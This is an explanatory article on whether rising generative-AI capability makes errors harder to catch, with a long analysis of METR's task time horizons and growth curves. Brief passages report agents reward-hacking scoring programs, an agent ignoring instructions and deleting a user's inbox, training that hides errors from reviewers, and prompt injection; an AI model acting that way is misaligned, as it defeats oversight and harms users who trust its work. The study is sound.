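# Rapid improvement in generative AI and whether its failures become harder to detect

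## The argument and its four premises

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images, code or other data and then produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini write answers to questions. AI agents can also send emails, edit files or run programs with little human oversight. Use has spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that at least 700 million people a week were using leading systems.

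All of these systems make mistakes. The best-known kind is the hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of a non-existent precedent cited in legal briefs and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that no real policy offered. They also report that hallucinations have generally become less likely.

People draw opposite conclusions from that. Pratik Verma, who runs Okahu, a company that helps people make better use of AI tools, is pessimistic. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the dangerous tool is the one that is mostly right, because users know not to trust one that is always wrong. The Bulgarian site Investor.bg relayed the article in 2026 under a headline meaning "AI is getting smarter, and catching its mistakes is getting harder". Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of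 the company Scaled Cognition, makes a similar argument in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). He calls the systems "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth.

On the other side, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that some AI researchers consider the hallucination problem overblown or misunderstood, and no reason to slow adoption. One interviewee wanted people to use generative AI twice as much as they did. He said the newer models that were found to hallucinate more attempt harder problems and guess repeatedly, so they have more chances to be wrong.

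### The premises

Written out in full, the worry is an argument with four premises.

1. Capability, meaning what a model can do at least some of the time on a defined kind of task, is rising fast.
2. The rise does not bring errors to zero.
3. The errors that remain are harder to catch.
4. Checking does not improve fast enough to compensate.

The conclusion is that undetected failures may grow, or change form, faster than safeguards adapt.

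Few people dispute that capability has risen. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The second premise is also easy to grant, because even one error in a million answers would satisfy it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 was significantly less likely to hallucinate than earlier models, but predicts that some hallucination will persist for as long as models work by predicting the next piece of text. The error rate has not always fallen, either. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025) reported that in the spring of 2025 new "reasoning" systems were producing incorrect information more often,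 and that the companies that built them could not explain why.

So the weight of the argument rests on premises three and four, and premise three has two quite different mechanisms behind it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that training can make the remaining errors harder to spot in AI systems that do safety research. Developers train models partly on human approval. Human judges mark down the mistakes they spot, so training makes those rarer, but they reward the mistakes they miss just as they would reward correct work. Over many repetitions, the surviving errors cluster where the judges are least likely to look. The paper adds that models may make "alien" mistakes, which reviewers have never learned to expect because a human colleague would not make them. In its example, an agent builds a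 test for deceptive behaviour and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose to the model under test. The paper concedes that many errors in AI-produced research are still relatively easy to catch. Its claim is mostly about what happens as people hand over work that is harder to verify.

The other mechanism is a change in the people who check the system's work. When a system performs well most of the time, they gradually check it less, a tendency known as automation bias. Adam Stein describes this in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay he wrote with the help of AI tools. In his example, a hiring manager asks an AI system to summarise and rank hundreds of applications, reads fewer of them himself, and slowly loses his sense of what a strong candidate looks like. When the system then invents a detail in someone's career, he has nothing to compare it with.

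Selection by human approval and reviewer carelessness are separate problems that need separate evidence and different remedies. Selection would produce hard-to-see errors even if every reviewer stayed fully alert. Careless reviewers would let errors through even if those errors looked exactly as they did five years ago.

The fourth premise is that AI's ability to do tasks grows faster than people's ability to check the results. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much less. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. This gap is a prediction of an economic model, not a measurement, and Catalini, Hui and Wu do not think it is inevitable. They argue that if societies scale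 up verification alongside AI, the same forces work in their favour.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reaches a similar result for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit material and a person must answer for the decision. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. In Naito's model, overload is certain if capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, but it never comes if capacity compounds at least as fast as the workload. The number of human reviewers plainly can't grow that fast, but the number of machine checkers might, and the argument could fail if it does. Naito replies that someone must then verify the verifier, which is an objection about accountability as much as about error rates.

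### What "more sophisticated" can mean

People who say that AI's problems are becoming more sophisticated may have any of three changes in mind.

An old kind of error can become harder to notice. Invented quotations are among the oldest faults of chatbots, and in May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected an article that had attributed one to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. According to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Because the words summarised his actual views, a reporter had little reason to suspect them.

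Omissions are even harder to detect, because the reader has to think of what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or a fabrication is on the page. Medical students at Yale worked with AI-drafted clinical notes that, Axios reports, often left out details such as how long the patient had had the symptoms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on chains of reasoning with various flaws and found that omissions were the hardest kind for both to detect.

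A second possibility is an error that only a capable system can make. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. It ignored her instructions and deleted the contents of her inbox, according to the article that Investor.bg relayed. A chatbot that can only write text cannot delete emails. The error was not hard to detect, and Yue posted screenshots, but she had no chance to catch it before it took effect.

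An ordinary error may also do more damage because people trust the system with more and don't check its advice. Three hikers in California used Gemini to plan an ascent of Mount Shasta, and the county sheriff claimed it advised them to carry much less food and water than they needed. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reports that the planned eight-hour ascent became a multi-day ordeal, and that the hikers spent a night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. The newspaper adds that it is unclear how much of this was Gemini's fault and how much was the hikers' own.

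### Accidents, misuse and reliability

The argument concerns accidents. If a criminal asks a model for a convincing scam email and gets one, the harm is real, but the model has not erred in the relevant sense. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate classes of risk. Prompt injection attacks fall between the two. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its own user. The user sees a malfunction, but the attacker caused it deliberately. Counts of accidental errors should exclude such cases because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defences.

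Capability is also different from reliability, which is how consistently a model does correctly what it is capable of doing. A model that solves a problem on half its attempts has the capability but is not reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve measures of reliability. One of them is (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate over several runs of the same task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Because an agent that always fails counts as consistent, the measure needs to be read alongside accuracy. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the paper found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This supports premise two and suggests that a model's error rate can't be inferred from its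 most impressive results, but it isn't evidence about whether the errors were hard to catch.

### Counting undetected errors

Three quantities settle how many errors get through. Call the number of outputs N. The error rate, r, is the share of outputs that contain an error that matters. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that a given checker finds before anyone uses the output. The number of undetected errors is then

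U = N × r × (1 − c).

Naito uses the same expression with different letters. The figures in the table below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Outputs | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, alert checker | 1,000 | 20% | 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Better model, catch rate collapses | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
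| The same, with three times the use | 3,000 | 5% | 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Better model, catch rate holds | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The same, with three times the use | 3,000 | 5% | 80% | 150 | 120 | 30 |

The 5% error rate is realistic for some tasks. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots for two weeks in February 2026, using 150 multiple-choice questions a day drawn from that day's BBC reporting. The three best systems answered between 93.7% and 95.6% of the questions correctly, an error rate of roughly 4% to 6%.

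In the second row, the model makes a quarter as many errors as in the first, but the user is no safer because the share of errors that the checker misses has risen fourfold, from 20% to 80%. The checker finds 160 mistakes with the weaker model and only 10 with the better one. Anyone who judges the tool by the mistakes they notice will conclude that it has improved sixteenfold, and may reasonably decide to use it more and check it less, which leads to the third row.

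The fourth row applies the same formula to the optimist's case. If the catch rate holds at 80%, undetected errors fall from 40 to 10, and use would have to quadruple to bring them back to 40. Pessimists also tend to overlook that a catch rate cannot fall below zero, which limits how many errors can go undetected. Once the error rate drops under 4%, a thousand outputs contain fewer than 40 errors, so even a user who checks nothing misses fewer errors than the careful user of the weaker model. Below that error rate, only growth in use can bring the number of undetected errors back to 40.

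Naito thinks growth in use should count against the technology where errors do severe harm, because society has to bear the total number of failures. For an individual, the share of bad outputs matters more, and that share is 4% in both rows two and three. The formula also ignores how much harm each error does. In the Mount Shasta kind of problem, people trust the system with more, which leaves U unchanged but makes each undetected error more harmful. When errors become less visible, c falls. A new kind of error raises r, and may also lower c if nobody has thought to look for it.

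The dispute is therefore about quantities that people can measure, though measuring them takes a lot of work. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies audits of whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It derives a minimum number of test cases that grows with the inverse square of the error rate if the auditor wants precision in proportion to that rate, so going from 20% errors to 5% would multiply the minimum by sixteen. Researchers can estimate a catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many the checker finds. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) did this, and combined reviews by AI models matched 56.7% of the planted errors. But people plant only the errors they can think of, so if Bowkis and colleagues are right about alien mistakes, a catch rate measured this way will be too high for the errors that premise three is about.

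## The task time horizon and what it measures

The usual evidence for premise one, that capability is rising fast, is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. The chart shows the length of software task that each leading AI model can handle, and the trend line climbs steeply. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively, and that METR accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies but no money.

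Ordinary tests are bad at showing a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each new benchmark, somebody writes a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. No single exam suits both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which six years later could write complex programs. METR solved this by rating every task by how long it takes a person, which puts trivial and very hard tasks on one scale.

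### From 228 tasks to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a person a few seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "Google this fact" as an example of a four-minute task. One of the longest tasks is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, following a 3,000-word specification. According to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to write the program.

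METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, which one very slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

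AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step, and runs it six separate times on each task. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives around eight runs for the original set-up.) Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. A program then scores the result as a success or a failure. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, so METR searches the runs for signs of it and has several people review the suspicious ones.

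Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes, and p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task of that length. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each time the human time doubles, log2(t) rises by one and the log-odds fall by β. At p = 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so log2(t) = α/β, and the model's 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

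This calculation does not include the agent's own working time. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, a common misreading that METR corrects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its results. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because the work could be split among many people. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

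The people whose times METR uses as the human baseline also start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks their times are probably longer than those of someone who already knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

### The series so far

The table below gives the 50% horizon for selected leading models. All rows but the last come from the table METR (2026) published in January with the new suite. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

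| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

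On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR wrote that month that the fix lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures for the newest models in the table are therefore probably somewhat high. Cotra gave her figure two days after the correction. A 20% error is small compared with the existing uncertainty, since the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom.

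In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, put the model's result at roughly 16 hours.

METR raised that limit on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is second-hand and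 comes from a changed set of tasks, so subtracting earlier readings from it would be a poor way to measure improvement. When METR last changed the set, in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

### Success half the time and success almost always

An agent that fails half the time is not much use to someone who can't check its work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is far shorter. On the older suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar figure, half an hour, for the programming tasks that agents could "reliably" complete at the end of 2025.

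These two numbers are enough to calculate the curve's slope, β. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, where the success rate is 80%, and 1 to 1 at 289 minutes, where it is 50%. The log-odds therefore fall from ln 4, or 1.386, to zero as task length grows by a factor of 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. This makes β 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third.

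Because the slope is gentle, high reliability requires much shorter tasks. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 4.595. Dividing that by the slope gives 11.3 doublings, and halving the 50% horizon of 289 minutes 11.3 times leaves about 7 seconds.

| Success rate | Odds | Task length, Claude Opus 4.5 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
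| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 7 min | extrapolation |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 2 min | extrapolation |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 7 s | extrapolation |

The 7-second figure is only illustrative, because it extends a fitted curve far beyond the two points used here, and the real curve may have a different shape near the top. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. For example, if the scoring program wrongly fails one task in a hundred, a perfect agent scores 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar.

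Near its 50% horizon, an agent tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the older suite. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

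So a good part of the gap between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes comes from differences between tasks of the same length. The horizon combines tasks that a model can't do at all with tasks that it does unreliably. This is partly good news for users, because they can learn which jobs an agent can't do, though not from how long those jobs would take them.

How a longer horizon affects the error rate depends on which tasks people hand over. Suppose Opus 4.5's horizon quadruples and the slope stays at 0.41. On 27-minute tasks, the failure rate drops from 20% to 10%, the improvement optimists have in mind. But a user who responds by handing over tasks four times as long is back at 20%, and each failure is now in nearly two hours' worth of work instead of half an hour's. The chart doesn't show which of these users is typical. It also doesn't show whether the failures are hard to catch, since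 the scoring program is designed to catch them. The chart is therefore evidence for premise one but has no bearing on premise three.

### Whether minutes measure difficulty

Marcus thinks the time horizon rests on a flawed premise, that the time a person needs for a task measures how hard it is for a machine. The worry is reasonable, since long multiplication takes a person minutes and a pocket calculator almost no time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, have tested the premise using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models.

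METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian drop that assumption in two models. The simpler one replaces log2(t) with f(log2(t)), where f is a spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces. The curve can be steeper in some places than in others but can never fall, and it is the same for all 26 AI models. The second model uses item-response theory, which testing experts developed to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time. It estimates each task's difficulty, largely from which AI models solve the task, and how that difficulty changes with human time. It also accounts for the tendency of related tasks to be similarly hard and of repeated runs to agree.

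METR's assumption holds up well over most of the range, where difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the line is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly harder for an AI model than a 3-minute one. A model that gets slightly better at 3-minute tasks also gets better at 30-minute tasks, so its horizon rises quickly from 3 minutes to 30. To get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, it has to master tasks that are clearly harder. Both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart, but the earlier one took much less improvement.

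To check that the bend was not an accident of fitting, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks in METR's suite into five groups. They fitted each statistical model on four groups and used it to predict results on the fifth. On all twelve measures of accuracy, both new models predicted better than a version of METR's formula with a single slope for every AI model. The gain comes largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the methods give nearly the same results, so the reanalysis changes the account of progress in 2023 and 2024 more than the picture of the current frontier.

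It doesn't overturn the trend either. METR's fitting doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth on the chart is an observation rather than an assumption of the formula. Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not challenge it. Their second model also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on minutes. Oddly, once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR may have been measuring general ability at software tasks and labelling it in minutes. In that case, the chart is a good guide to which models are better, but "a four-minute model" and "a fifteen-minute model" are much closer in ability than they sound.

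The straight line may not continue for tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again there, and that METR's usual formula would not show it. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a work week, so the chart now extends into that range.

Marcus's objection is stronger outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to AI success in video understanding. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found it a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The video result comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons were longer or shorter, and it expects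 horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single time horizon given for "what AI can do" therefore describes only software tasks.

### Long tasks and messy work

In the January suite, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the rest had estimated times. The shortage of long tasks matters most for the newest models, because METR can only locate the point where a model succeeds half the time if it has enough tasks on both sides of it. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little left to show where its ability ended. David Rein of METR said: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Adding long tasks helps. When METR raised their number from 14 to 31,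 the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The tasks are also unusually tidy, which is a harder problem to fix. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task requires the agent to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few involve a scarce resource, and very few punish a single mistake. This last difference matters most for counting undetected errors, because an agent that makes a mistake in one of METR's tasks can usually recover and still pass, whereas mistakes in Summer Yue's inbox were harder to recover from.

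Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He also criticizes METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are fair objections to what investors and commentators read into the chart, but they weaken much less the narrower claim that models have become far better at software tasks with checkable answers.

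However, METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths. METR's original suite consists mostly of such tasks, so the chart shows performance on the kind of work where models have improved most.

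OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the work of the company's own researchers, which is closer to an ordinary job. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

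By these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours inside OpenAI, compared with about a work week on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such gaps as proof that the benchmark badly misleads people about current capabilities. Some of the gap may come from how task length is defined. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and if OpenAI counts the hours needed by a researcher who knows the code, its tasks are harder than METR tasks of the same length. That alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than tenfold, and Naam is probably right that messy work accounts for much of it. But the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so agents are improving outside the benchmark too.

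### The computing budget

A horizon also depends on how much computing the tester allows. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a 2026 study in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this cap across seven benchmarks. The horizon for frontier models was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

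Long tasks need far more tokens than short ones. AISI compared token use with human time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks of its own. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. A fixed token cap therefore stops agents on the long tasks that would show the limits of what they can do. AISI's cybersecurity task "The Last Ones" takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill. METR guards against this by checking whether each model had enough tokens, but the check gets expensive as horizons approach a week.

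More computing helps most where an agent can test its own work, as in programming, where it can run the code it has written. Going from one million to ten million tokens raised success rates on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, all the models' scores levelled off within the standard token budget.

Newer models make better use of a large token budget than older ones, although AISI also found that they scored worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. A larger budget therefore affects the trend as well as individual horizons. On cybersecurity tasks, the growth in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI concludes that any estimate of how fast the frontier is moving depends partly on the tester's token budget.

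## Whether improvement is exponential

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, though people often call METR's trend "exponential" and mean only that it is very fast. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and two hours in six months. If growth is exponential, the horizon reaches four hours after one year and 16 after two. If growth is linear, the horizon gains one hour every six months and reaches three hours after one year and five after two. If growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks and the horizon passes 16 hours before the two years are up. S-shaped growth starts out like exponential growth and then levels off.

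The S-shape causes most of the trouble, because its early part is so hard to tell from an exponential. The standard S-curve is the logistic:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon at time t, K is the ceiling and r sets the speed. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when h is half of K and stops gaining more hours each year than the year before. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves

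h(t) ≈ K·e^(r(t − t₀)),

which is an exponential that doubles every (ln 2)/r. The true curve lies below it by the fraction h/K, so a model at 10% of the ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. METR's error bars are far wider than that.

Early data are also almost useless for estimating the ceiling, K. If K doubles and t₀ moves later by one doubling time, the approximate formula gives the same numbers. A technology that will level off at month-long tasks can therefore have nearly the same early history as one that will level off at ten-year tasks.

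### How fast, and since when

A doubling time of d days is equivalent to a yearly growth factor of 2^(365/d). The first row below comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and the next five from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row converts the round figure of four months.

| Models released since | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
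| 2019 | original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 | January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | original | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| (round figure) | | 4 months | 8 times |

These differences compound. Three years at the slowest rate lengthen the horizon about 39-fold, and three years at the fastest about 5,000-fold.

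Most of the spread in doubling times comes from the start date. In METR's January data, the horizon hardly moved between the GPT-4 of March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and the GPT-4 of November 2023, at 3.6 minutes. A line from the March model to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes in November 2025, gives a doubling time of about 150 days. Starting from the November model gives about 115 days, because the line leaves out the eight flat months. METR fits its trend to all the leading models rather than to two, but the start date has the same effect. A trend that starts in 2024 covers only fast years, so it gives a shorter doubling time than one that starts in 2019 and includes slow years too.

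The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. Short periods also contain few models, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* expressed low confidence in its 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out after METR had calculated the January rates, so it offers a fair test of them. Just under a year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour. Starting from that figure, a 207-day doubling time predicts a little over three hours for Opus 4.6, a 131-day one about six hours and an 89-day one about fifteen. Cotra's figure was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, which excludes the 207-day prediction but includes the other two. *METR's data can't distinguish between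 trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, or a sevenfold increase a year, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. If growth is exponential, the best single estimate of the doubling time for recent years is around four months.

### The argument for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that improvement may not be exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. METR's original study had claimed that such a curve would put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues' curve put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. On their measure of fit, the logistic curve typically missed a model's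 horizon by about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential curve missed by about 18.

They also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, the horizon is a product:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The term b is the ability of the base model, which comes from more data and larger networks. The term r is the reasoning ability gained by training models to work through problems step by step, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The two abilities multiply because reasoning training helps little without a strong base model. Each ability follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning.

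Ge and colleagues prove that, before any component levels off, the product of k identical S-curves has an exponential growth rate k times that of a single curve. Growth then slows as each component passes its inflection point, and it stops after the last one levels off. A series of separate breakthroughs can therefore look like a single exponential, and extrapolating it assumes that another breakthrough will arrive in time. This is the paper's best idea, and it doesn't depend on the curve fitting.

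The curve fitting is weaker. Ge and colleagues measured the errors of the simple S-curve in minutes, whereas METR measures errors on a logarithmic scale. In minutes, missing GPT-4's horizon by a factor of two adds almost nothing to the total error, because that horizon was only about five minutes on that suite. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and the six years before them barely affect it. Over those years the doubling time got shorter, which a logistic curve cannot reproduce because its doubling time can only get longer. Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison with METR's fit unfair, note that their own models have more parameters, and describe continuing exponential improvement as plausible. Nevertheless, the version for the ICML machine-learning conference is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

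Results from newer models count against both forecasts. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109, so an inflection in June at roughly 100 minutes implies a ceiling of about 200. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same suite, and METR had added it to its chart seven weeks before the date on the paper. The interval for that score begins at 110 minutes, however, so it is too noisy to settle the matter. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence. If the ceiling is raised by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon was when METR changed the tasks, it is about five hours, which is still below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

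The two-part model stays close to METR's original trend until early July 2026 and then flattens. Extending a 207-day doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six hours for that date. The reasoning curve is then roughly halfway up, so its remaining growth can at most about double the total. If the base curve has little left to add, the plateau comes at around twelve hours. Opus 4.6 reached that level in February, and the later figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are higher.

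These results count against two particular curves. They don't rule out a plateau, because someone can always add a third breakthrough to the product and move the last inflection point later. But if people can adjust the theory this way after every surprise, they can't use it to predict when the slowdown will come.

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason follows from the algebra above, but it also means that the data can't rule out a ceiling.

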